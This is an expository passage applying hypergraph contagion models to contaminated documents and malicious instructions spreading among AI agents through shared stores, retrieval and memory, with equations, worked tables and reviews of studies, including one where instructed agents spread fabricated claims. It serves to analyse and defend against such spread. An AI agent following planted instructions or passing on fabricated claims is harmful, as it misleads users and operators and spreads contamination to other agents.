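Most of these models also add the infection rates from separate groups. Bodó and colleagues contrast this sum, f(i₁) + f(i₂), where i₁ and i₂ are the numbers of infected contacts in two groups, with f(i₁ + i₂), which pools the contacts. If infection requires at least three infected contacts, an agent with two in one group and one in the other is at risk only if the contacts are pooled. A language model processes all its retrieved passages in one context, so pooling may be more realistic for claims that several documents support. A hypergraph model can include pooling by making infection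 depend on the total number of contaminated documents in the context.

In *Epidemics on Hypergraphs*, Higham and de Kergorlay also assume that f has a continuous slope near zero. Their strongest results require f to be concave, meaning that each additional infected member adds no more to f than the previous one did. The linear and saturating forms are concave, as are power laws with ν of at most 1. "At least one" is also concave if it is written as min(i, 1), which has the same values for whole numbers.

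### When an infection must die out

Higham and de Kergorlay use the matrix W = I·Iᵀ, which is the matrix of the pairwise projection with each agent's hyperdegree left on the diagonal. Let λ(W) be its largest eigenvalue, a measure of how strongly sharing documents can amplify a small infection. The condition in *Epidemics on Hypergraphs* is

β·f′(0)·λ(W)/μ < 1

where f′(0) is the slope of f at zero. When few agents are infected, f is close to a straight line with this slope, and the infection probabilities change according to the matrix βf′(0)W − μ times the identity matrix. If the condition holds, all eigenvalues of that matrix are negative and a small infection shrinks. A concave function never rises above its starting line, so the straight-line calculation overestimates the spread at every level. The infection then dies out from any starting point.

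*Mean Field Analysis of Hypergraph Contagion Models* replaces f′(0) with f(1) in the condition for a small infection to die out. The earlier approximation evaluates f at the average number of infected members, which can be a fraction such as 0.1. The actual number is always whole, so f(1) is the relevant value. Under the "at least one" rule, f steps from 0 to 1 at i = 1, so its slope at zero is zero and the earlier condition would wrongly predict that every small infection dies out.

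The new condition is also less restrictive for concave functions. In a simulated population of 400, Higham and de Kergorlay found that it raised the highest β at which extinction can be guaranteed from 0.0268 to 0.0369 for 2 ln(1 + x) and from 0.0494 to 0.0629 for arctan(x).

For concave functions, they also limit the expected time to extinction in a population of N agents:

expected time ≤ (ln N + 1)/(μ − βf(1)λ(W))

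With 1,000 agents, μ = 0.2 per day and βf(1)λ(W) = 0.1 per day, the infection takes at most 79 days on average to disappear. If βf(1)λ(W) is 0.19 per day, this limit rises to about 790 days, so an infection below the threshold may still last a long time.

In the example with six agents and three documents, λ(W) is 5.67. With μ = 0.2 per day and f(1) = 1, the formula guarantees fast extinction if β is below 0.035 per day. This limit is stricter than necessary because the diagonal of W lets agents infect themselves. Without the diagonal, the largest eigenvalue is 3.92 and the limit on β is 0.051 per day.

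When f is not concave, a small infection dies out if βf(1)λ(W)/μ is below 1. Extinction is guaranteed from any starting level if this expression is still below 1 after replacing f(1) with the largest value of f(i)/i, the highest risk per infected member. The table applies both conditions to the forms above, again with up to five infected members.

| Form | f(1) | Largest f(i)/i | A small infection dies out if βλ(W)/μ is below | Any infection dies out if βλ(W)/μ is below |
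|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, saturating, at least one, power law with ν = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Power law with ν = 1.5 | 1 | 2.24 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Threshold of three | 0 | 1/3 | No limit | 3 |
| All others infected | 0 | 1/5 | No limit | 5 |

The two limits coincide for the forms without reinforcement. For the others, there is a range in which a small infection dies out, but the conditions don't rule out that a larger one could last. Bistability can occur only in this range, although the conditions alone don't prove that it does.

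Different kinds of document can have different functions. The matrix for small infections is then the sum of the documents' contributions, each multiplied by that document's f(1). If readers of the report in the example adopt its claim only after two infected agents have entered it, then f(1) = 0 for the report, and the largest eigenvalue falls from 5.67 to 3.62. Applying the same rule to the retrieved passage, which has only two readers, lowers the eigenvalue only to 5.56. Requiring a second source therefore does more to limit small infections when it applies to the widely read report than when it applies to the passage.

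To apply these conditions, an operator needs to know only each agent's hyperdegree and how many documents each pair of agents shares. Higham and de Kergorlay see this as an advantage for data collection, but add that a more refined analysis might give sharper limits.

### How a minimum dose can create reinforcement

St-Onge, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Universal nonlinear infection kernel from heterogeneous exposure on higher-order networks*, show that reinforcement can arise without social pressure. They derive it from two features of physical infection: people spend very different lengths of time in a place, and the body can clear a small enough dose of a pathogen. They call the infection function an "infection kernel" and write it in terms of ρ, the infected share of a group.

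In the simplest version of the argument, a person who stays for a time τ receives a dose dτρ, where d is the rate of dose accumulation. The person becomes infected if the dose exceeds a minimum K, which requires a stay longer than

τ_c = K/(dρ)

Lengths of stay follow a Pareto distribution. If the shortest stay is 1, the share of people who stay longer than τ is τ^(−α). The infection probability is the share who stay longer than τ_c = K/(dρ), which is (dρ/K)^α, so it is proportional to ρ^α. Doubling the infected share ρ halves the necessary stay τ_c, which multiplies the number of people who stay long enough by 2^α.

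With α = 1.5, K = 1 and d = 0.1, an infected share of 10 per cent requires a stay of 100 time units, and 0.1 per cent of people stay that long. At 20 per cent, the required stay is 50 time units, and 0.28 per cent of people stay that long. Doubling the infected share therefore multiplies the risk by 2.83. With α = 0.5, it would multiply the risk by only 1.41, because very long stays would be common and many people would exceed the minimum dose even at low infection levels.

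In the full model the dose is random, and St-Onge and colleagues show that the exponent α often doesn't depend on K or on the exact dose distribution. They therefore call the result universal, but it holds only under certain conditions. The necessary stay τ_c must be much longer than the shortest stay and much shorter than the time the body takes to clear an insufficient dose. For one set of parameters, the power law fails once more than about 10 per cent of the group is infected. Very large doses must also be rare enough, because if their probability falls more slowly than that of long stays, the dose distribution determines the exponent.

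Reinforcement of this kind is hard to detect at the start of an outbreak. If each of the other nine members of a ten-member group has a 1 per cent chance of being infected, 96 per cent of exposures involve exactly one infected member. If the chance is 20 per cent, 35 per cent of exposures do. St-Onge and colleagues point out that a linear model is therefore a good approximation while infection is rare, even if the kernel is nonlinear. A linear model could likewise fit data from a small outbreak among agents but fail to predict faster growth later.

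### Agents that read at different rates

Agents plausibly differ in how much they read. A research agent might open hundreds of passages while a scheduling agent opens two. If we substitute the number of passages for the length of stay, St-Onge and colleagues' argument seems to predict reinforcement among agents as well.

But a contaminated passage is a discrete dose, which can change the exponent. In their supplement, St-Onge and colleagues consider doses that arrive one at a time at random (a Poisson distribution) and a person who needs at least K doses to become infected. Apart from borderline cases, the exponent is the smaller of α and K. If one dose is enough, the exponent is at most 1, so there is no reinforcement, however uneven the exposure.

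A small calculation illustrates this for two populations in which agents read an average of four passages a day. In one, every agent reads four. In the other, 90 per cent of agents read two and 10 per cent read 22. Each passage is contaminated independently, with a probability of 1 or 2 per cent, and an agent adopts the content once it has read enough contaminated passages on the same day.

| Passages needed | Reading | Infected per day at 1% contamination | At 2% contamination | Ratio |
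|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Equal | 3.94% | 7.76% | 1.97 |
| One | Uneven | 3.77% | 7.15% | 1.89 |
| Two | Equal | 0.06% | 0.23% | 3.95 |
| Two | Uneven | 0.21% | 0.75% | 3.53 |

If one contaminated passage is enough to infect an agent, doubling the contamination slightly less than doubles the risk, whether or not all agents read the same amount. If an agent needs two, doubling the contamination raises the risk almost fourfold when all agents read the same amount, and somewhat less when reading is uneven. The reinforcement therefore comes from the need for a second passage. When two passages are needed, uneven reading still raises the overall risk, by a factor of 3.6 at 1 per cent contamination, because the 10 per cent of agents that read most account for about 96 per cent of the infections.

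How long an agent retains what it reads is the equivalent of how long the body takes to clear a small dose. An agent that keeps nothing between tasks can combine two contaminated passages only if it reads both during the same task, while an agent with long-term memory could combine passages it read weeks apart. Longer memory can therefore strengthen the effect of repeated exposure even if the agent reads no more.

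The calculation counts each contaminated passage as a full dose. But two copies of the same text may amount to a smaller dose than two texts from apparently independent sources, and an agent that opens the same file twice may gain no new reason to believe it. St-Onge and colleagues derive the exponent for pathogens, which don't have this redundancy. Experiments are needed to determine whether K is 1 or 2 for a given language model and what counts as a separate dose.

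### Evidence from language models

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues write that higher-order contagion models have had little empirical validation. For language models, it helps to separate instructions from false claims, because they can succeed in different ways.

An agent may follow an instruction in a contaminated document after reading it once, without being persuaded that any fact is true and even if every other passage is harmless. The "at least one" form is therefore a reasonable first assumption. The linear form is better if copies with different wording each have an independent chance of success. Wu and colleagues compared tasks with and without an unsafe history, so their experiment covers only i = 0 and i = 1 and did not measure the effect of a second contaminated source.

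A false claim may have to compete with correct passages. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 540 fabricated claims, each placing a named entity in the wrong category. The claims ranged from highly plausible to impossible. The researchers instructed some agents, the fabricators, to promote a claim. The other agents, which they call honest, had no instruction to favour it and could accept it, reject it or remain uncertain.

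All agents could search a simulated web that at first contained only clean background pages. In an opening round, the fabricators sent messages to their neighbours and published supporting articles. In each later round, agents searched the web, read their neighbours' latest messages, stated their position and updated a private memory. Fabricators then published more articles, and so did honest agents that had accepted the claim. Yu and colleagues report that up to 96.0 per cent of honest agents accepted the fabricated claims by the final round.

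This acceptance rate is the outcome of a whole outbreak, so it cannot be converted directly into f(i). Yu and colleagues vary the number of fabricators, but each fabricator supplies both messages and articles in every round. If three fabricators each publish one article per round, the web contains 15 of their articles when honest agents search it in the fifth round, in addition to any from honest agents. An agent that accepts the claim in that round may be reacting to several articles, to its neighbours' opinions or to its own memory of earlier rounds. The final acceptance rate could be high whether agents need one article to accept the claim or many.

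In one of their control experiments, acceptance remained high when honest agents never published articles, so the spread did not depend on newly convinced agents adding to the evidence on the web. The fabricators' output and messages between agents were enough. This fits a model in which a few sources reach many readers, but it doesn't exclude reinforcement from the fabricators' repeated articles.

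Their tests of countermeasures suggest that f should also depend on the number of correct sources. Targeted refutations and corrections by the platform reduced false beliefs more than general precautions did. The most effective intervention cut acceptance from 84.4 per cent to 27.8 per cent, but none eliminated it. In the standard forms of f, which count only infected sources, a correct document has no effect.

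The number of correct passages also complicates the design of a direct test. Suppose an agent retrieves five correct passages and accepts whatever the majority support. It changes its answer at three false passages if experimenters replace correct passages with false ones, but at six if they keep all five and add false ones. The same agent appears to have two thresholds, so a measured curve is meaningful only if the number of correct passages at each point is known.

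Averages over many agents can also mislead by hiding reinforcement. If five equal groups of agents have thresholds of one, two, three, four and five passages, the share that adopts rises by 20 percentage points with each passage. The average looks proportional although four of the five groups need more than one passage. Averaging is less likely to suggest reinforcement where there is none. Suppose half the agents have a 20 per cent chance of adopting after each passage and the other half never adopt. One passage then infects 10 per cent of agents, and two independent passages infect 18 per cent, less than the 19 per cent expected if all agents were equally susceptible. Differences in susceptibility always lower the combined figure in this way, so a reliable result well above 19 per cent would be evidence that the passages reinforce each other.

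## Discontinuous transitions and bistability

If reinforcement is strong enough, a tiny change in transmission can raise the long-run share of infected agents from zero to a large fraction. Higham and de Kergorlay's extinction conditions show only where such a jump might happen. The simplicial contagion model can confirm that it happens, because the model's equation has an exact solution.

### The model with pairs and triangles

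In the model of Iacopini and colleagues, pairs transmit at rate β, and triangles add a rate β_Δ when both other members are infected. If agents belong to ⟨k⟩ pairs and ⟨k_Δ⟩ triangles on average, the equation has the same form as under collective contagion:

dρ/dt = −μρ + β⟨k⟩ρ(1−ρ) + β_Δ⟨k_Δ⟩ρ²(1−ρ)

Two rescaled rates simplify the equation: λ = β⟨k⟩/μ for pairs and λ_Δ = β_Δ⟨k_Δ⟩/μ for triangles. With time measured in average infection periods (1/μ), it becomes

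dρ/dt = ρ[(1−ρ)(λ + λ_Δρ) − 1]

The product (1−ρ)(λ + λ_Δρ) is the ratio of new infections to recoveries. The infected fraction grows when this ratio is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1, so any steady state other than ρ = 0 must satisfy

1 = (1−ρ)(λ + λ_Δρ)

With λ = 0.8 and λ_Δ = 2.5, the ratio of new infections to recoveries is 0.8 when almost no agents are infected, so a small outbreak shrinks. As ρ rises, more triangles have two infected members, and the ratio climbs to 1.09 at ρ = 0.34. It then falls because fewer susceptible agents remain. The ratio crosses 1 at ρ = 0.15 and ρ = 0.53.

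The two crossings are the solutions of a quadratic equation:

ρ± = [λ_Δ − λ ± √((λ_Δ + λ)² − 4λ_Δ)] / (2λ_Δ)

They are real numbers only if λ + λ_Δ is at least 2√λ_Δ. For λ_Δ > 1, the infected state therefore appears at

λ_c = 2√λ_Δ − λ_Δ

For λ_Δ = 2.5, λ_c is about 0.66. At λ_c, the two solutions coincide at ρ = 1 − 1/√λ_Δ, or 37 per cent, which is the lowest level at which the infected state exists.

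If λ_Δ is 1 or less, the infected fraction does not jump. Triangles raise it but leave the threshold at λ = 1. At λ = 1.1, for example, the infected fraction is 9 per cent without triangles and 21 per cent with λ_Δ = 0.8. Reinforcement therefore produces bistability only when it is strong enough, with λ_Δ above 1.

### Critical mass and hysteresis

The table gives the steady states for λ_Δ = 2.5.

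| λ | Critical mass (unstable) | Infected state (stable) | Is the infection-free state stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | None | None | Yes |
| 0.7 | 26% | 46% | Yes |
| 0.8 | 15% | 53% | Yes |
| 0.9 | 7% | 57% | Yes |
| 1.1 | None | 62% | No |

Between λ_c and 1, the system is bistable, and the lower solution ρ₋ is the critical mass. An outbreak dies out if it starts below ρ₋ and grows to the infected state if it starts above. At λ = 0.8, a seed of 14 per cent dies out, while a seed of 17 per cent grows to 53 per cent.

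The state of such a system depends on its history, which is known as hysteresis. Suppose λ rises slowly from 0.5 and a few infected agents arrive from time to time. The infections they introduce die out until λ passes 1, when the infected fraction jumps to about 60 per cent. Slowly lowering λ back below 1 doesn't end the outbreak, which persists until λ reaches 0.66, where the infected fraction drops from 37 per cent to zero.

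A temporary rise in transmission can have the same effect. With a recovery rate of 0.2 per day and λ = 1.1, a seed of 1 per cent grows to 15 per cent in about 90 days. After that, bringing λ back to 0.8 no longer ends the contagion.

Resetting infected agents ends an outbreak only if it brings the infected fraction below the critical mass. At λ = 0.8, the infected state is 53 per cent of the population and the critical mass is 15.1 per cent. Resetting 70 per cent of the infected agents leaves 15.9 per cent of the population infected, and the outbreak returns to 53 per cent. Resetting 72 per cent leaves 14.8 per cent infected, and the outbreak ends.

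An operator would not see the difference quickly, because growth and decline are both slow near the critical mass. At the same recovery rate, the two outbreaks stand at about 17 and 14 per cent a month later. The boundary is also sharp only in the deterministic equation. Among 1,000 agents, the two resets leave 159 and 148 infected, and chance could easily make the larger outbreak shrink or the smaller one grow.

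Lowering transmission first makes a reset much easier. Cutting λ from 0.8 to 0.7 reduces the infected fraction only from 53 to 46 per cent, but it also raises the critical mass to 26 per cent. The operator then has to reset 43 per cent of the infected agents instead of 71 per cent.

### How well simulations match the formula

Iacopini and colleagues tested the formula on random simplicial complexes with 2,000 nodes, in which each node had about 20 neighbours and belonged to about six triangles. They started with either 1 or 40 per cent of the nodes infected. With λ_Δ = 0.8, the transition was continuous at λ = 1. With λ_Δ = 2.5, the infection could persist below λ = 1, and in the bistable range only the larger seed led to a lasting outbreak.

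They also followed single runs from many different seeds at λ = 0.75, where the formula gives a critical mass of exactly 20 per cent and an infected state of 50 per cent. The predicted critical mass accurately separated the runs that died out from those that lasted. Repeating the hysteresis experiment with 500 to 4,000 nodes barely changed the result.

The agreement is good partly because the nodes in these complexes are similar and mix at random, roughly as the equation assumes. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report that a more accurate approximation, which accounts for correlations between pairs of nodes, predicts a slightly smaller bistable region.

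For more realistic structures, the researchers used face-to-face contacts that sensors had recorded every 20 seconds in a workplace, a conference, a hospital and a high school. They grouped the contacts into five-minute windows, identified pairs and triangles, and kept the 20 per cent that occurred most often. They then generated larger artificial populations with the same statistics, in which people averaged 21 to 32 neighbours and belonged to an average of 7 to 18 triangles.

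In all four settings, the transition was continuous at λ_Δ = 0.8 and discontinuous at λ_Δ = 2, with a bistable region. This supports the qualitative result, though the quantitative comparison with the formula covers only the random complexes. The contagion was simulated on real contact data, so the experiment doesn't show that any real behaviour spreads this way.

### Larger groups

A triangle is a small readership. Iacopini and colleagues also solve the case in which only groups of D + 1 members transmit, and only when all D others are infected. The infected state then appears when the rescaled group rate reaches

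λ_D = D^D/(D−1)^(D−1)

and it appears at ρ = 1 − 1/D. Groups of three need a rate of 4 and jump to 50 per cent, groups of four need 6.75 and jump to 67 per cent, and groups of five need 9.5 and jump to 75 per cent. Under this strict rule, larger groups make an outbreak harder to start and more extensive once it does.

Groups of four can also produce two stable infected states. Suppose pairs transmit with λ = 1.05 and groups of four transmit with a rescaled rate of 5 when the other three members are infected. Infections then equal recoveries at three nonzero levels of infection, 7, 20 and 73 per cent, of which 7 and 73 are stable. An operator who has seen a steady 7 per cent for months might think the infection is minor, but if a disturbance pushed it above 20 per cent, it would rise to 73 per cent.

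The extreme case is a group that contains everybody, like a message board that all agents read. In *Social contagion on higher-order structures*, Barrat, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues (2021) analyse this structure as a "hyperblob", an ordinary network plus one hyperedge that joins all the nodes. This hyperedge transmits only when the infected fraction reaches a threshold.

As an illustration, let the rescaled pair rate be 0.5, and let the board infect every susceptible agent at a rescaled rate of 0.5 while it is active. Pairs alone can't sustain the infection. With the board active, the infected fraction settles at 41 per cent. Three thresholds then give three outcomes:

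| Board becomes active at | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 30% infected | Bistable, with a critical mass of 30% |
| 45% infected | Always dies out, because 41% is too low to keep the board active |
| One infected agent | Settles at 41% from any seed that does not die out by chance |

The board has the same readers in all three rows, so the critical mass in the first row comes from the threshold.

### Documents that agents must read in pairs

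The same comparison is possible in the earlier model with two equations, one for agents and one for documents. In that model, susceptible agents adopt the content at rate a·y(1−ρ), where y is the contaminated share of documents. Suppose instead that an agent needs two contaminated documents. If the agent picks two documents independently, both are contaminated with probability y², and the agent equation becomes

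dρ/dt = −μρ + a·y²(1−ρ)

Like the original, this version is only an illustration. The document equation does not change. With the recovery, cleaning and writing rates μ, δ and b all set to 1 for simplicity, it gives y = ρ/(1+ρ) in a steady state. Putting this into the agent equation and dividing by ρ gives

a = (1+ρ)²/(ρ(1−ρ))

The right-hand side is smallest at ρ = 1/3, where it equals 8, so no infected state exists for a below 8. At a = 8, one appears with a third of the agents infected. In the original version, where one document is enough, the infected fraction is (a−1)/(a+1), which rises continuously from zero at a = 1.

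| a | One document sufficient: infected agents | Two documents needed: unstable state | Two documents needed: infected state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | None | None |
| 2 | 33% | None | None |
| 7 | 75% | None | None |
| 8 | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 82% | 16% | 57% |
| 20 | 90% | 6% | 80% |
| 100 | 98% | 1% | 96% |

More readers per document mean a higher adoption rate a. If one document is enough to infect an agent, a higher a greatly raises the infected fraction but without a jump, so a large readership alone does not create a discontinuous transition in this model. The jump appears when agents need a second document, and even at a = 100 a sufficiently small seed still dies out.

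The two-document requirement protects the agents at a = 7, where the infection always disappears. At a = 10, the infection can persist in more than half of the agents, but small test outbreaks would mislead the operator because every one up to that point would have died out.

The critical mass in this version depends on agents and documents together. At a = 10, the unstable state has 16 per cent of agents infected and 14 per cent of documents contaminated. In numerical solutions from other starting points, a lasting outbreak requires about 34 per cent of agents to be infected if all documents start clean, or about 22 per cent of documents to be contaminated if no agent starts infected.

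These boundaries also determine which clean-ups succeed. In the infected state at a = 10, 57 per cent of agents are infected and 36 per cent of documents are contaminated. Resetting every agent fails because the contaminated documents remain above their boundary of 22 per cent. Cleaning every document fails because the infected agents remain above their boundary of 34 per cent. But resetting every agent and cleaning half of the contaminated documents ends the outbreak. If one contaminated document were enough to infect an agent, this combined clean-up would also fail, because R would be 10 and the remaining documents would restart the infection.

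The term y² assumes that the two documents are contaminated independently and that the agent treats them as separate evidence. If one is a copy of the other, a single infected writer may supply both, and the protection is weaker.

### When a simple contagion jumps

A jump does not prove that the observed content itself spreads by reinforcement. *Simplicially driven simple contagion* (Lucas, Iacopini and colleagues, 2022) analyses two contagions in the same population. Contagion A follows the simplicial model. Contagion B is simple, but people who have A catch B more easily, by a factor ε. B has no effect on A. The paper's example is a disease that spreads faster among people who have adopted risky behaviour.

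For AI agents, A might be the habit of treating notes in a shared store as verified, which an agent adopts when several others already have it. B might be a malicious instruction that a single document can pass on. This hypothetical pairing shows how a jump could arise even if no agent needs a second copy of the instruction.

When B is rare, a share ρ_A of the agents has the habit, and these agents are ε times as susceptible. B can grow if

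λ_B(1 + (ε−1)ρ_A) > 1

where λ_B is the rescaled pair rate of B. If λ_B is 0.8, B dies out on its own. If A follows the example above, with λ_A = 0.8 and a triangle rate of 2.5, its share is either zero or 53 per cent. With ε = 1.75, the left-hand side is 0.8 in the first case and 1.12 in the second. Solving the full equations of Lucas and colleagues gives a long-run level for B of zero or about 10 per cent, depending only on whether A started above its critical mass.

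As λ_A increases, B jumps at the same point as A if the influence of A is strong enough. The critical value is

ε_c = (√λ_AΔ − λ_B)/((√λ_AΔ − 1)λ_B)

where λ_AΔ is the triangle rate of A. In the example, ε_c is 1.68. With a weaker influence, B first appears at a higher λ_A and grows continuously from there, although its final level may still depend on how A started.

Lucas and colleagues also solved equations that track each of 2,000 nodes in a random simplicial complex, varying only the starting level of A, from 0.1 to 35 per cent. When A was in its bistable range, B reached one of two long-run levels, depending on where A started. An observer who recorded only B would have seen identical conditions lead to different outcomes.

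The right response depends on the cause. Lowering B's infectivity reduces its prevalence gradually, but pushing A below its critical mass can make B collapse. In the example, an operator who broke the habit in enough agents could stop the instruction from spreading without detecting any copies of it.

If contagion A influences contagion B but not the reverse, A must itself be bistable to produce a jump. Two simple contagions can also produce a jump, but only if each helps the other spread. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues mention such cooperative diseases as one of a few cases in which jumps occur on ordinary graphs. Another is a network that changes in response to infection. For example, if a school replaces infected teachers, the replacements may also become infected, so more teachers in total carry the disease home.

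### What an observer would have to measure

The number of infected agents over time is not enough to identify reinforcement. *Interacting contagions are indistinguishable from social reinforcement* (Hébert-Dufresne, Scarpino and Young, 2019) proves that for almost any outbreak of two simple contagions that help each other in a well-mixed population, there is a reinforcement model with the same infection curve. As the first contagion spreads, a growing share of its carriers also has the second and transmits more strongly, so the average transmission rate rises with the infected fraction, as it would under reinforcement.

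Knowing the network was not enough to tell the two processes apart. In simulations with 10,000 nodes, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues counted how many infected neighbours each node had when it was infected. These counts distinguished both processes from an ordinary simple contagion, but not from each other. Telling them apart requires data on who carries both contagions.

For shared documents, an observer would therefore need to log three things at each exposure: how many contaminated documents were in the agent's context, whether the agent adopted the content, and whether it already had the suspected driver, such as the habit of trusting the store. An invented example shows why the third is essential. Each document independently leads an agent to adopt the content with probability 5 per cent if the agent lacks the habit and 30 per cent if it has the habit. The habit is more common in teams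 with more contaminated documents, so 10 per cent of the agents exposed to one document have it, compared with 80 per cent of those exposed to two.

| Agents | Adoption after one document | Adoption after two | Expected after two if documents act independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the habit | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| With the habit | 30% | 51% | 51% |
| All agents in the log | 8% | 43% | 14% |

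Reinforcement looks strong in the combined figures, although neither group shows any. Differences in susceptibility hide reinforcement when the mix of agents is the same for one document as for two, as in a randomised experiment. In a log, the mix can change with the number of documents, so these differences can also make reinforcement appear where there is none.

*Emergent contagion complexity* (Tang, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) finds the same effect in simulated networks. The researchers divided 256 nodes into two communities with few links between them. Every node followed a simple contagion, but the infection probability per infected neighbour was 1 per cent in one community and 4 per cent in the other. A single infection function fitted to all the nodes was S-shaped, which is usually read as a sign of reinforcement. The effect disappeared when the communities were weakly separated or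 when susceptibility depended little on community.

Tang and colleagues can separate the two explanations without knowing which nodes are more susceptible. They fit models with one, two or more infection functions and check how well each predicts nodes left out of the fit. In their simulations, one function was enough when all nodes followed the same reinforcement rule, and two were needed for the mixture. They have tested only simple cases, and nobody has yet identified the effect in real outbreaks. Their method also assigns each node to a permanent class, so it might fail for a driver that agents gain and lose.

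The order in which nodes become infected also helps identify the type of contagion. In *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks*, Cencetti, Contreras and colleagues (2023) compare this order with each node's number of neighbours and its number of triangles per neighbour. From a single simulated outbreak, their classifier distinguished simple, threshold and group contagion with 84 per cent accuracy across nine real contact networks. Its accuracy stayed above 70 per cent when only a random fifth of the nodes was visible, but was lower when it had data only on the first infections. The classifier was not trained on driven simple contagion, so it might label such a process as either simple or complex.

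Another approach is to examine whole groups. *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems* (2024) reports that group interactions in a social contagion model produce synergy, which is information available only from the joint state of several nodes. *Cross-order induced behaviors in contagion dynamics on higher-order networks* (2026) adds that a measure based on pairs of nodes depends much less on group mechanisms than synergy does. A log that records only which two agents interacted could therefore miss the relevant signal. But Xie and colleagues note that there is still no standard procedure for inferring higher-order mechanisms from time series.

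Experiments can resolve more than logs can, for example by varying the starting level of the instruction while leaving the habit alone. If the instruction spreads by reinforcement in its bistable range, it persists only when its starting level is high enough. If it is a simple contagion driven by the habit, its long-run level depends on the starting level of the habit and not on its own, apart from chance extinction.

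In a second experiment, an operator can copy a single agent with and without the habit and give each copy a random number of contaminated documents. If adoption in both sets of copies matches the prediction that assumes documents act independently, the habit is driving the jump. If adoption is well above that prediction within each set, the documents reinforce each other. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues consider such measurements practically impossible in real social systems, where countless ideas interact unseen. Agents are easier to study because an operator can control what they remember and read. But the operator still has to suspect the right habit and then estimate the strength of any reinforcement, because weak reinforcement does not produce a jump.

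## How the number of readers per document changes the spread

In most of the examples so far, all groups had the same size, but real readerships vary. The group-size distribution p_n gives the share of documents with n readers, and the membership distribution g_m gives the share of agents that read m documents. The averages ⟨n⟩ and ⟨m⟩ are linked because every 1 in the incidence table adds one reader to a document and one document to an agent. The example with six agents and three documents has nine memberships, so ⟨m⟩ is 9/6 = 1.5 and ⟨n⟩ is 9/3 = 3.

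### Why agents mostly find themselves in large groups

Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents with three sizes of readership:

| Readers (n) | Documents | Share of documents (p_n) | Memberships | Share of memberships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 900 | 90% | 4,500 | 54% |
| 20 | 90 | 9% | 1,800 | 22% |
| 200 | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 24% |

Documents with 200 readers make up 1 per cent of documents but account for 24 per cent of memberships, where a membership is one reader's link to one document. A document with n readers contributes n memberships, so the probability that a random membership belongs to a document with n readers is n·p_n/⟨n⟩, where p_n is the fraction of documents with n readers and ⟨n⟩ is the mean number of readers per document. Here ⟨n⟩ is 8.3, and 200 × 0.01/8.3 = 0.24.

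This weighting matters for the first steps of an outbreak. An infected agent that writes to one of its own documents at random exposes ⟨n(n−1)⟩/⟨n⟩ others on average, which is 54. An estimate based on the average document, which has 8.3 readers, would be only about seven.

A similar bias applies to agents. An agent reached through a document tends to read more documents than the average agent, and it reads ⟨m(m−1)⟩/⟨m⟩ other documents on average. If half the agents read one document and half read seven, the average is four, but an agent reached through a document reads 5.25 others on average. If every agent read four, that number would be three.

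### Tracking the state of each group

A mean-field equation cannot represent a population in which a few large groups are full of infected agents and the rest have none. *Influential groups for seeding and sustaining nonlinear contagion in heterogeneous hypergraphs* (St-Onge, Iacopini and colleagues, 2021) uses approximate master equations, which can represent this case because they track how many members of each group are infected.

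They use the power-law infection function from the earlier comparison of forms: with i infected members, each susceptible member of a group becomes infected at rate βi^ν. An exponent ν above 1 represents reinforcement. Let F(n,i) be the share of groups of size n that have exactly i infected members. This share changes according to

dF(n,i)/dt = μ(i+1)F(n,i+1) − μiF(n,i) + (n−i+1)[β(i−1)^ν + h]F(n,i−1) − (n−i)[βi^ν + h]F(n,i)

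The first two terms describe recoveries. A group enters state i when one of its i+1 infected members recovers, and leaves state i when one of its i infected members recovers. The last two terms describe infections, which each susceptible member can catch inside the group or, at rate h, from its other groups.

If a group of four has two infected members, and μ = 0.2, β = 0.02, ν = 2 and h = 0.01 per day, each of the two susceptible members becomes infected at rate 0.02 × 2² + 0.01 = 0.09. The group therefore moves to three infected members at rate 0.18 and to one at rate 0.4.

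The outside rate h couples the groups. To find it, the researchers first calculate r, the average infection rate that a susceptible agent faces from one of its groups:

r = Σ βi^ν(n−i)F(n,i)p_n / Σ (n−i)F(n,i)p_n

Both sums run over all n and i. The factor n−i weights each group by its number of susceptible members. h is r times the average number of other groups a susceptible member belongs to.

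A second set of equations tracks S_m, the susceptible share of agents with m memberships:

dS_m/dt = μ(1−S_m) − m·r·S_m

The equations describe what happens inside a group exactly, but they approximate everything outside it by using the same h for all groups of the same size. They also assign memberships to groups at random, which leaves out the overlap between readerships.

St-Onge and colleagues compared the equations with simulations on two real hypergraphs. The first came from face-to-face contacts among 242 people at a primary school, in groups of at most five. The equations agreed quite well with the simulations on this hypergraph, and almost perfectly after the researchers shuffled the memberships and enlarged the population tenfold. The second hypergraph linked 57,501 computer scientists through joint publications with up to 25 authors. The equations misjudged both the threshold and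 the infected fraction for this one, mostly because real co-authorships are not random.

### The invasion threshold and the bistability threshold

The invasion threshold is the epidemic threshold for β. It is easiest to understand through L(n), the average number of further infections in a group of size n after one member brings the infection in from outside. This count includes reinfections and continues until the group is clean. For the power-law infection function,

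L(n) = Σ [(n−1)!/(n−i−1)!]·(i!)^(ν−1)·(β/μ)^i, summed from i = 1 to n−1

For a group of two, this is just β/μ. The condition of St-Onge and colleagues for the threshold can then be written as

[⟨m(m−1)⟩/⟨m⟩] · [⟨n·L(n)⟩/⟨n⟩] = 1

The left-hand side is a reproduction number with the same form as Britton and colleagues'. The first factor is the average number of other groups an infected agent belongs to, and the second is the average outbreak size in each, weighted by group size.

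The bistability threshold ν_c is the smallest exponent at which the transition becomes discontinuous. To find it, the researchers set β to the invasion threshold and examine how the infection rate r responds to a small increase in infection elsewhere. If the response grows more than proportionally, the infected fraction jumps, and if it grows less than proportionally, the fraction rises smoothly. The boundary is at

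⟨m²⟩²/⟨m⟩² − ⟨m³⟩/⟨m⟩ + (⟨m(m−1)⟩/⟨m⟩)³·K/2 = 0

where K is the curvature of r as a function of h, at h = 0. If all agents have the same number of memberships, the first two terms cancel and the condition is K = 0. With four readers per document, ν_c is about 1.91 if each agent reads three documents and about 1.81 if each reads four.

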